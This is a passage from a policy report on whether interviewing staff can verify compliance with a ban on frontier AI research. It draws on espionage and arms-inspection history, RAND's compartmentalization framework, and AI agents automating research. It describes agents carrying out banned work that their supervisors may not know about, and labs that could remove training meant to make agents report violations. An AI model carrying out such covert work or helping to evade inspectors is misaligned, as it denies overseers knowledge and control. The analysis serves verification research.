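Two other spies had far more junior positions. David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos. As a technician he could not have attended the colloquium, but he worked on moulds for the explosive lenses that compressed the plutonium, and he passed on sketches of them. George Koval monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, a job that took him through many buildings. He was much like the union representative whom Groves had feared, and the public did not learn of his spying for decades.

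These four men chose to help the Soviet Union, so their cases are little guide to how candid an ordinary employee would be with an inspector. The cases do show which staff had information to give, and an inspector working down an organisation chart would have reached two of the four last.

### A technician at Vector

In January 1991 a team of British and American experts visited Vector, a Soviet virology institute in Siberia. They came because a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had told British intelligence that the Soviet Union was running a large biological weapons programme, in breach of the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The programme operated behind a civilian front, and the hosts at Vector had prepared cover stories and restricted the visitors' access.

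The British member David Kelly later described the visit in his own writing and to journalists. He learned from a junior member of the laboratory staff that they were handling smallpox. In some versions he had the interpreter repeat the answer to be sure. Senior staff denied it. The story rests on the visitors' recollections, and the details vary between tellings, but the substance has good support. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command of the organisation that ran Vector and left for the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the institute had tested a smallpox weapon in aerosol form a month before the visit.

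The technician's answer was valuable because the world's governments had agreed, after the eradication of smallpox, to keep the virus at only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Its presence in Siberia was suspicious whatever the purpose of the work. The technician only had to name the virus, and did not need to know whether the research was offensive or defensive, or whether a treaty banned it.

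It may even have helped that the technician knew so little. By some accounts, this person was too junior for the security services to have coached. Managers also share cover stories on a need-to-know basis, and someone who does not know that a fact is incriminating has no reason to hide it. Strict need-to-know rules can therefore leave some participants who know a damaging fact without recognising it, as well as those with strong reasons to lie.

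The case is still weaker evidence for interviews than it first appears. The visitors knew from Pasechnik's information where to go and what to suspect, and some were specialists who understood at once what smallpox at Vector would mean. An inspector without that preparation might have heard the same answer and not followed it up. It is also a single success, and the other people the team spoke to during the visits evidently revealed nothing so clear.

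### Sincere false alarms

Secrecy also leads people to believe in things that are not there. During the work at Los Alamos, residents of Santa Fe, thirty miles away, told one another that the army was building a home for pregnant servicewomen, or a new kind of submarine. Groves's memoir describes a stranger on a train who, not realizing he was speaking to the military commander of Los Alamos, confided that packs of wild African dogs patrolled the site and had torn people to pieces. The stranger claimed to be one of the few people in Santa Fe who knew what was happening there. An inspector who had questioned him would have heard a confident and almost entirely false report, based on the facts that the site was secret, fenced and guarded.

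Before the 2003 invasion, many of Iraq's generals wrongly believed that their country still had chemical weapons. The United States invaded on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons and was trying to make nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for them after the invasion, concluded in its 2004 final report, known as the Duelfer Report, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed production. When Saddam told senior officers a few months before the invasion that there were no such weapons, they were surprised, and morale suffered.

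The group's first leader, David Kay, told the US Senate in January 2004 about interviews with Republican Guard generals. The generals truthfully said that they did not have the weapons and had not seen them, but they wrongly believed that the units to their right or left had them. An inspector who had asked every commander whether Iraq had chemical weapons might have heard many sincere but false confirmations.

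The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study for the US military based on captured documents and interviews with captured officials, looked at why such beliefs lasted. Months after the fall of Baghdad, some senior officials still thought Iraq might have a hidden capability, though they insisted they had no direct knowledge of one. They reasoned that Iraq had used chemical weapons before and might need them again, that the regime was capable of running a secret programme without telling them, and that many Western governments seemed certain. Saddam had also encouraged the doubt, because he wanted Iran and his domestic enemies to fear him, while also wanting to persuade the United States that the weapons were gone.

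The second reason comes directly from compartmentalization. Officials who know that the regime keeps secrets from its own ministers can't treat the absence of any sign of a programme as evidence that there isn't one, as officials in an open organisation could. They may instead assume whatever seems likely. The Western governments' certainty made this worse, because officials could adopt the foreign suspicion and repeat it to investigators, who could mistake it for confirmation from inside.

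The Iraqi officials spoke to interrogators after their government had fallen, so most had little left to protect. An employee still working for a suspected organisation would be under more pressure and might keep such beliefs private. But the inspector has the same problem in both cases. Generals who would say "the unit next to ours has them" whether or not the weapons existed provide little evidence, and ten who agree add little more, because they are all reasoning from the same rumours and history.

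Compartments can therefore mislead an inspector in either direction, because a calutron operator can honestly answer "no" and a general can honestly answer "yes" about something neither has seen. The technician at Vector was junior to almost everyone else the visitors met, but had seen what they needed to know about.

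## How AI companies divide up what their staff may know

AI companies have begun to divide up their research much as the Manhattan Project did, mostly to stop rivals and foreign governments from stealing it. Their most valuable secrets are often short ideas that an employee could give away in one conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, is the most detailed account of how a company could protect such ideas. It sets out five levels of security, with compartments that get stricter from the second level up. The measures are meant to stop spies and thieves, but most of them would hamper inspectors too.

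### Why the secrets leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, such as a better way to train a model, adjust it after training, or run it cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the compute that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival who stole a few of these insights could save years of work.

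Insights are harder to guard than a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A company can keep the weights, one enormous file, on a few well-protected servers, but an insight exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Even the most valuable insights can be simple. Experts at a workshop RAND held in May 2025 said that an idea as simple as the attention mechanism, which nearly all of today's language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

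The twenty experts RAND consulted worried most about people. An adversary could bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of its own agents hired. It could also use elicitation, an intelligence technique of steering a friendly conversation until the other person reveals sensitive information. AI researchers are easy targets because they like discussing their work and may not know which details are secret. Former employees may not realise that something they remember is a trade secret.

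To keep its insights secure, a company has to limit how many people know each one and how much any one person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle of insight security, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed that it is important.

### Dr. Chen at five levels of security

Each level in the framework is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the level below it. Level 1 should stop an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, and level 5 could plausibly stop a state that assigns 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which level a company should choose.

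They illustrate the levels with an invented lab. One of its teams has developed a training recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that produces a capable model with much less compute than competitors need. Dr. Chen is on another team, which chooses training data, and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. Suppose an agreement has banned work on such recipes and an inspector asks Dr. Chen what she knows.

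If the lab has almost no security, Dr. Chen messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Level 1 adds ordinary protections, such as encrypted and logged messages, but anyone who can sign in can still open the other team's files. Dr. Chen and many of her colleagues could describe the recipe in detail, say who wrote it and tell the inspector where to find it.

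At level 2 the lab follows the need-to-know rule informally. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends back a summary of how the results vary with the data. She could no longer explain how the recipe works, but she could say that it exists, roughly what it achieves and which team owns it. An inspector checking only whether the lab was breaking the ban could learn nearly as much from her as before.

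At Level 3, the lab formalizes this habit. It documents its compartments, gives them code names that reveal nothing (ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for Dr. Chen's), and uses its computers to enforce the boundaries. An ALPINE researcher sends SUMMIT a summary through a monitored channel, leaving out the techniques and settings. This triggers an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. Dr. Chen could tell the inspector that ALPINE exists and that its members have an efficient way of training models. She could probably also name some of them, since the teams aren't physically separated at this level.

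Her knowledge hardly changes at level 4, but sharing documents would be riskier for her. Each compartment now has its own encryption keys, so a spy who took over every SUMMIT server would find none of ALPINE's files. Two authorised ALPINE members must approve her request. Her copy of the summary carries a marker unique to her, and the operating system tracks any document she makes from it. If she gave the inspector a copy and it later leaked, the company could trace it back to her.

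At level 5 the teams work in separate, shielded facilities, and nobody belongs to both. Dr. Chen's request goes through administrators who are allowed to see who is asking for what, but not the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on removable media with two people present. Dr. Chen could still tell the inspector that a compartment called ALPINE has a training recipe and how that recipe responds to data, but she could not name anyone to interview next because she does not know who works there.

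Even so, Dr. Chen is a better witness than most of her colleagues, because her job gave her a reason to ask about the recipe. Someone on her team who never needed anything from ALPINE might know only the code name, or not even that. A lab that wanted to keep the recipe secret could give ALPINE its own data specialist, so that nobody in SUMMIT would have to ask. The scenario therefore probably overstates what a typical employee could report at levels 3 to 5.

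The level 5 administrators are in the opposite position to Dr. Chen, since they know how to reach ALPINE's members but not what those members do. An inspector who interviewed both could learn from Dr. Chen which compartment to ask about and from the administrators whom to contact there.

### Why security and verification conflict

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it as a success of level 5 that a recruited insider can reveal only their own compartment, so an adversary has to mount a separate operation against each one. An inspector who relies on interviews would likewise have to find a candid person in every compartment.

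Suppose that 20 of the illustrative lab's 400 staff work on a restricted project, that each understands it well enough to reveal it, and that candour is 0.3. Twenty random interviews would expose the project about 26% of the time. If the lab split the same 20 people into two compartments of ten, and the inspector could recognise the violation only by combining an account from each, the chance of getting both accounts would be about 2%. People who hold a harmless-looking piece may talk more freely, as the technician at Vector did. But even if all of them told the inspector everything they knew, the chance would rise only to 16%, and the inspector would still have to notice that the two accounts fit together.

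Security measures can make staff less candid as well as less informed. From level 2, staff learn to recognise people trying to get secrets out of them. This is sensible training for a conference, but it could also make staff guarded with an inspector who, like a spy, hopes they will let something slip. At level 4 the company watches for unusual meetings, monitors communications and requires staff with the most sensitive access to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At level 5 it restricts travel and may house staff on site. Whatever the company's reasons, these measures would make it harder for a frightened employee to contact an inspector privately.

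One of the level 4 measures could mislead an inspector. The company plants slightly altered versions of its secrets, such as a training recipe with a few settings changed, and waits to see which version leaks. An employee who received an altered version might sincerely describe a recipe that nobody at the lab uses.

The conflict is sharpest over the inspectors. At level 5, only people cleared by a single country may see the most sensitive insights, and the company does not routinely share them with foreign governments or foreign nationals. Inspectors under an agreement between the United States and China would include people this rule is meant to exclude. An inspector who questioned staff in every compartment would also see more of the research than the company allows its own staff to see. General Groves refused to let a union representative gain such an overview at Oak Ridge.

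People who want restrictions on AI often want strong security as well, because a ban on developing dangerous methods achieves little if anyone can steal the ones that already exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that governments and developers may need to limit what researchers publish. It also urges developers to secure their algorithmic secrets, and describes this as probably more neglected than securing model weights. But if labs followed this advice, their staff would know less and could tell inspectors less.

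Companies can protect their techniques from spies and still allow some inspection, because an inspector may need to know only what kind of work is going on. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties to an agreement could settle in advance what whistleblowers may disclose. Staff could give a high-level description of a possible violation and say what to investigate, but could not hand over models, data or code outside a system that protects confidentiality. The same limits would suit interviews. They would work less well for insights that consist mostly of knowing that something is possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, a concept that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. A high-level description of such a project could give away most of what the company was protecting.

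A few security measures would even help an inspector. Level 4 includes compulsory holidays and job rotation for people with powerful access, so that a temporary replacement might notice misuse. Each replacement is another person who might know about restricted work, and is probably more candid than the person they replaced.

### What records compartments create

A company needs written records to run formal compartments, because its computers need a list of whom to admit and its staff need to know which rules apply to them. The framework therefore requires a good deal of paperwork, most of it starting at level 3.

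| Record | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Authorization list | Who has access to a compartment |
| Register of compartments | What each compartment is for, and which systems and files belong to it |
| Key to the code names | Which work a name such as ALPINE refers to |
| Compartment-specific nondisclosure agreement | That a particular person joined a named compartment and accepted its rules |
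| Transfer log | What passed between compartments |
| Entry log for high-risk areas (level 4) | Who went into a room, and when |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about when authorization lists begin. Their overview mentions the lists at level 2, but their detailed account introduces them at level 3, together with code names and special nondisclosure agreements. The detailed account makes more sense, since it describes level 2 as relying on managers' judgement.

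If it is right, an inspector might do worse at level 2 than at level 3. At level 2, informal need-to-know sharing hides a project from most of the staff without producing a list of those who know about it, so the inspector has to guess whom to interview. At level 3 fewer people know, but the lab has written down their names. In the illustrative lab, questioning the informed people directly exposed a violation far more often than random interviews did. A good list could therefore more than make up for the secrecy if an agreement gave inspectors the right to see it.

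At Level 4, the company also writes its most important records, such as security and access logs, to media that nobody can overwrite, so that an insider cannot erase evidence of what they did. Managers who later wanted to hide a project from an inspector would also find these records hard to alter.

Other measures destroy evidence. From level 2, the company securely wipes or destroys old devices and documents that might contain insights, and at level 4, working copies of sensitive data expire automatically. Only authorised people may see the key to the code names, so an inspector might have a complete list of ALPINE's members and still not know what ALPINE was.

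The lists also show who is allowed to know about a project, which differs from who does know. Someone on a list may know little about the project because they joined last week or only keep the servers running, and an employee who isn't listed may have overheard a conversation. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code has broader access than any single employee, and its suggestions may reveal parts of a restricted project to someone outside the compartment. Security staff at frontier AI companies told the RAND team that this worries them. The possibility of such leaks gives inspectors a reason to interview a few people who are on no list.

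Outsiders currently see little of this paperwork. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their most advanced systems internally, says that one of the main gaps in outside oversight is not knowing who has access to those systems. It recommends that companies show selected outsiders their internal usage policies, which set out the staff and AI systems that may use an advanced model, and under what conditions. Such policies would cover the use of finished models, so an inspector would also need the equivalent for research projects.

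### What companies do now

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had introduced a policy called information tenting. SiliconANGLE (2025), City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* and Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* all retold that report, so they are not independent evidence.

According to City AM, tenting at OpenAI separated even senior staff from one another, depending on their project. Maginative gave the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, code-named Strawberry internally. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. OpenAI also disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, SiliconANGLE wrote.

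One of the unnamed people said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that over time OpenAI began to give people access to only the particular things they needed. If that is accurate, anyone with access could at first have told an inspector about the whole project. Under the later policy, more people would know part of the project and fewer would know all of it, which is closer to the split project in the calculation above.

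The measures tightened after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Compartments offer little protection against distillation, because it requires only the answers any customer can get. The episode seems to have prompted a general tightening instead of a defence against distillation in particular.

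Clearance by project and a code name both belong to level 3 of the RAND framework. The reports do not establish that OpenAI used the level's other measures, such as special nondisclosure agreements or monitored transfers between compartments. The rule about shared offices implies that cleared and uncleared staff worked near each other, so some uncleared staff probably knew that a secret project existed.

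On 1 October 2026, OpenAI told CBS News that it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. Washenko's *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (2026) reported the allegation that the researchers had passed information to an outside AI safety group.

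If the allegation is true, the three did something close to what an inspector would ask of them, but without any legal right to do it. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that their dismissal also raised questions about independent testing. Colleagues who saw it may be more careful about what they tell outsiders. An agreement could give interviewees protection that a company's own policies do not, but they would be more candid only if they trusted that protection.

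In October 2026, Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators who would also have employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as the third of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation.

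Such a rule would need to specify which employee's access applies. In an open company, employee-level access covers nearly everything, but at level 3 or above there is no standard employee-level access, because each person's access depends on which lists they are on. The extent of METR's access therefore depends on how Anthropic divides up its research.

These reports do not describe how Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic separate their projects from one another, and what unnamed people said about OpenAI in 2025 is a poor guide to those companies in late 2026. The RAND work gives a rough idea of the industry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already follow the practices in the lower levels of their framework, but they also describe need-to-know sharing, which begins at level 2, as a real departure from the open culture common at many organisations. This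 probably means that many companies have the technical protections of level 2 but apply its need-to-know rule only to some projects. An inspector would still have to establish how each lab works before relying on what its staff said.

### What compartments cost research

Compartments slow a company's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to be a minimal burden. They think staff would notice the constraints at level 3, though defence contractors and other regulated companies already work under similar ones. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a company operates, and might be impossible without the government's help. Some preparations, such as secure buildings and staff vetting, could take years.

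They single out the level 5 ban on belonging to more than one compartment as especially hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Dr. Chen's team, for example, cannot choose its data well without knowing something about the recipe. At level 5, a question she could once have settled with a chat message takes several people and a physical handover, and if the summary leaves out something she needs, she has to start again. The calculating group at Los Alamos worked much faster once its members knew the purpose of their sums, which suggests that restricting what people know can slow their work considerably.

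SiliconANGLE reported that, according to unnamed people, OpenAI's compartments had similarly made it harder for teams to collaborate and had slowed development. People who dislike a policy may be more likely to complain to journalists, and the report did not include an estimate of the time lost.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what it would cost to protect algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the costs qualitatively, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the question as open. The RAND experts may not have been the best people to estimate the cost, since most worked in security and only one of the twenty had expertise in AI research. They did not dispute that strong protection would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it would be worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that this depends on how valuable a company's insights are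 and who is trying to steal them.

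## How automation reduces the number of people who know

Compartments limit what each person knows, but a project still needs enough people to do the work, and they solve problems more slowly when they can see only part of the project. AI agents ease both constraints for a lab with something to hide. A manager can tell an agent the full aim of a restricted project and give it every relevant file without adding to the number of people an inspector could usefully question.

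Human teams find secrecy hard partly because they have to recruit. Everyone they approach learns some of the plan, including those who decline. An agreement that made the research a crime would also shrink the pool of willing recruits. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier AI research would then fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher also suggests that the authorities could pose as covert projects to catch researchers willing to join one. A project that relies on AI agents approaches fewer people, so it runs these risks less often.

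Baker and colleagues think automation could weaken all three of their personnel checks (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering), because all three depend on large groups finding it hard to keep secrets.

### One project, from idea to large-scale test

Suppose a lab wants to develop a better optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training data) despite an agreement banning such work. A researcher proposes a change to the rule. Engineers write it into the training code, and colleagues review the code. The team trains hundreds of small models, with and without the change, and restarts the runs that crash. Someone compares the results and picks the most promising version. The team then tries that version in a much larger training run, which requires a senior manager to release thousands of chips and operations staff to keep them working.

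If people did all of this work, perhaps forty of the illustrative lab's 400 staff would know about the optimiser, and twenty random interviews would have about a 45% chance of exposing it. The table shows who would still take part as the lab handed more of the work to AI. The numbers in its last two rows are illustrative and assume the same candour of 0.3.

| Stage | People run the project, AI helps with the code | A researcher sets the goal, agents do the work | AI also chooses the goals |
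|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researchers | One researcher, perhaps choosing among agents' suggestions | Nobody |
| Code | A few engineers and reviewers | A reviewer, if the lab insists on one | Nobody |
| Small experiments | Researchers | Nobody, once the agents have chips | Nobody, once the agents have chips |
| Analysis | Researchers | The researcher, who may read only a summary | Nobody |
| Large-scale test | Researchers, a manager, operations staff | The researcher, a manager, operations staff | A manager, operations staff |
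| People who would know | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Chance that 20 interviews expose it | 20% | 6% | 1.5% |

The count leaves out operations staff, who can keep a cluster running without learning what it is for. In the last column, the only person counted is the manager who released the chips. That manager may have given an instruction as broad as "make training cheaper" and might not know that the agents had worked on an optimiser.

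However much of the research is automated, the large-scale test requires people because it uses so many chips. A project that stopped before that test could involve almost nobody.

### Fewer people, more chips

Scher claims that a sufficiently automated project would need only compute. It would need compute both to run its experiments and to run the agents that think up ideas and write the code. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. Automation leaves an inspector with fewer people to interview but more chips to look for, and whether that helps the inspector depends on how many chips the project needs.

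Small experiments need very few chips. Scher's figure for the compute behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 comes from Barnett (2025). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 innovations used in those models and estimated the compute behind each from the original papers. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit on total operations equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine. One H100 at its full rated speed could do that many in about eleven hours. The experiments for AdamW, a widely used optimiser, took less than half as many.

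Some kinds of research need more hardware. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied were faster ways of doing the same calculations, which take few operations to test but can require many chips at once. Research on ZeRO, a method of spreading training across chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that an idea holds up at scale, so the true totals were higher. But researchers short of compute would probably use it more carefully than the researchers Barnett studied, who had plenty. The hardware used to develop new innovations has also grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s, more than sixty times what the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. Part of the growth may reflect how much hardware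 researchers had, so an inspector should not assume that unmonitored hardware will be too small for new innovations.

A covert project would still have to find out which of its ideas work in large models. Epoch AI distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help models of every size, from compute-dependent ones, whose benefits depend on scale. Layer normalization, a compute-independent technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common today. Researchers could discover a method like that on a few chips and be fairly confident in it. But according to research that Scher cites, several of the most important innovations are compute-dependent. Researchers found one of these, the Transformer, with small experiments, but they needed much larger ones to learn how valuable it was.

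Large tests would be more likely than small ones to expose a project. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor most large clusters, and Scher proposes that they also review the training code on those clusters for unfamiliar methods. A team that tested its new optimiser on a monitored cluster would have to get past that review. A team that built its own large cluster would need suppliers, builders and an electricity provider, all of them potential witnesses.

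A formula for the pace of research gives a rough idea of how far agents could make up for a shortage of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Under this formula, a covert project with a thousandth of a lab's research chips would need about 285 times the lab's labour to keep up. With equal labour, it would advance at about 4% of the lab's pace. Nobody has tested the formula at such extremes, and a violator may be content with slow progress if everyone else has stopped. But the formula suggests that a few people with many agents and few chips would be much slower than an open lab.

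### How much agents could do by late 2026

The evidence for automation is strongest in coding and experiments. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In METR's original measurements, the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still growing fast but becoming harder to measure. A 50% success rate matters less when software can check the result and the agent can try again.

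Anthropic has described a much larger project that needed very little human direction. In September 2026 it published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the proof language Lean. Mathematicians had begun a public effort in 2024 to produce such a proof and expected it to take years. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents finished in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. The only human mathematical guidance came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally gave instructions such as which theorem to finish next.

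If that had been restricted research, twenty random interviews at a large company would almost certainly have missed Peng. But the task suited agents unusually well, because they were following a published proof and Lean checked each step, so nobody had to judge whether the results were right. Even so, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University designed, which kept a map of what the agents still had to prove. An optimiser project has a similar check in its early stages, since software can measure how well a small model has learned, but only an expensive run can confirm that the gain holds at scale.

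Besides direction, agents need computing power. Those working on the proof produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in eleven days, an average of 6,300 a second. Scher notes that running models takes relatively few chips, but a covert project would need these on top of the chips for its experiments. It would also need a capable model, which a frontier lab already has but an outside group would have to obtain. This is why Scher wants companies to guard their models' weights.

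Evidence about whole labs is harder to interpret. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main finding, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". This would put Anthropic between the first two columns of the table, with people still central to the most important work.

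Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. The think tank IFP noted that, as of August, independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is clear only when one counts the unreleased models METR could see.

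Even a real doubling in the pace of progress would not prove that fewer people take part in each project, because a lab can also speed up by giving the same researchers more chips. Tadepalli argues that once the growth in research compute is included, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes instead that AI labour has already produced a large speed-up without running into a shortage of compute, but thinks a shortage could still appear later. An inspector would learn more from the number of people who work on a typical project, which a figure for the pace of progress does not provide.

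Staff surveys also do not show whether fewer people know about each project. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model. But METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey on model use gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. A researcher who feels four times as productive may be working alone on what used to be a team's project, or may be finishing four projects with the same team.

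The main evidence against full automation is that models do poorly at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They do much better when software can score the result. In an Anthropic experiment that IFP describes, models spent five to seven days proposing and testing their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%.

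AI agents' poor judgement is a weaker protection against secret projects than it may seem. One person with good taste can choose among the ideas of many agents, so a project might still need one or two researchers, but not forty. Without such a person, agents could test more ideas by experiment, but this would take more chips and so make the project easier to detect.

Company leaders expect even that minimum to disappear soon. IFP cites OpenAI and Anthropic leaders who estimate that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks the company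 has already crossed it. The threshold concerns speed, so a company could meet it while its research staff are still working.

### Staff numbers and who remains

Labs can automate research without shrinking. A company with competitors has good reason to keep its researchers and have each direct more agents, so that it can run more projects at once. The contributor counts that Baker and colleagues compiled predate most of agents' current abilities, so the counts can't show whether teams have shrunk since.

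Automation would make an inspector's interviews less effective if it shrank teams but not labs. If it cut the illustrative lab from 400 staff to 40 and the optimiser team from 40 to four, twenty interviews would cover half the lab and expose the project about 48% of the time, slightly more often than before. If the team fell to four but the lab kept all 400 staff, twenty interviews would expose the project 6% of the time, because the other 396 people would be doing permitted work and would truthfully deny knowing of anything else.

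Even if AI systems can do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including organisational leaders, staff who build or maintain data centres, and people who oversee AI systems in use. Leaders would know the most and have the strongest reasons to lie. Data-centre staff would probably know nothing about an optimiser, but they could report that a cluster existed. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster above the 16-chip limit would be a violation if inspectors had not been told of it. Overseers are a less dependable source because a covert project could operate without them unless it were required to have them.

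An agreement might also make the agents themselves a source of evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could skip or remove this training, but whoever did so would know something worth asking about. Scher argues that inspectors would also benefit because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Inspectors could search everything an agent wrote, but only on chips they knew about.

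Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose several facts that an inspector at a declared lab could use to estimate how many people would know about a project. These include how many employees can use the internal models, how senior they are, how long the models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last of these is probably the most useful. If experts read nearly every change, someone has at least looked at the code for a new optimiser. If they read one change in twenty, possibly no one has seen it, even at a lab with thousands of employees.

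## What people know about research done by AI agents

An expert who reads a change to the training code may not understand what it does. The calculations so far have counted people as either informed or uninformed, which works for a secret like the smallpox at Vector, because the technician could reveal it by naming a virus. But someone who supervises AI agents can know a good deal about a project and still be unable to say whether it broke a rule.

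### Four states of knowledge

Suppose a researcher tells a group of agents to make training cheaper, and the agents develop a new optimiser, which the agreement bans. The researcher might understand the method, know only the result or know only the goal. If the agents began the work as an offshoot of another task, the researcher might not know it happened.

| State of the supervisor | What they could tell an inspector | What they could not say |
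|---|---|---|
| Understands the method | How the new optimiser works and what it replaced | Perhaps which other ideas the agents tried and dropped |
| Knows only the result | That small models now need 20% less compute, and since when | Whether a banned optimiser or permitted engineering produced the saving |
| Knows only the goal | What they asked for, when, and how many chips the agents could use | Whether the agents found anything |
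| Does not know the work took place | Which agents can start experiments without asking anyone | Anything about this project |

If the inspector asked "Has anyone here developed a new optimiser?", only a supervisor who understood the method could say yes. A supervisor who knew only the result would truthfully say they weren't aware of any, but could answer "Has training become cheaper this year, and can you explain why?" A supervisor who knew only the goal could answer "What have you asked agents to work on?"

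Whether someone counts as informed therefore depends partly on what the inspector asks. In the version of the optimiser project that agents mostly run, four of the lab's 400 staff would know about the work, and interviewing twenty staff at random would have about a 6% chance of exposing it. If only one of the four understood the method, and the inspector asked only about methods, the chance would fall to 1.5%.

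Supervisors can also move between these states by asking an agent to explain what it did or by forgetting the explanation a month later.

### What people remember of work they delegate

Most of the evidence comes from programming. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic in which 52 software engineers, most of them junior, were given two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, knew that a quiz would follow, and took the quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

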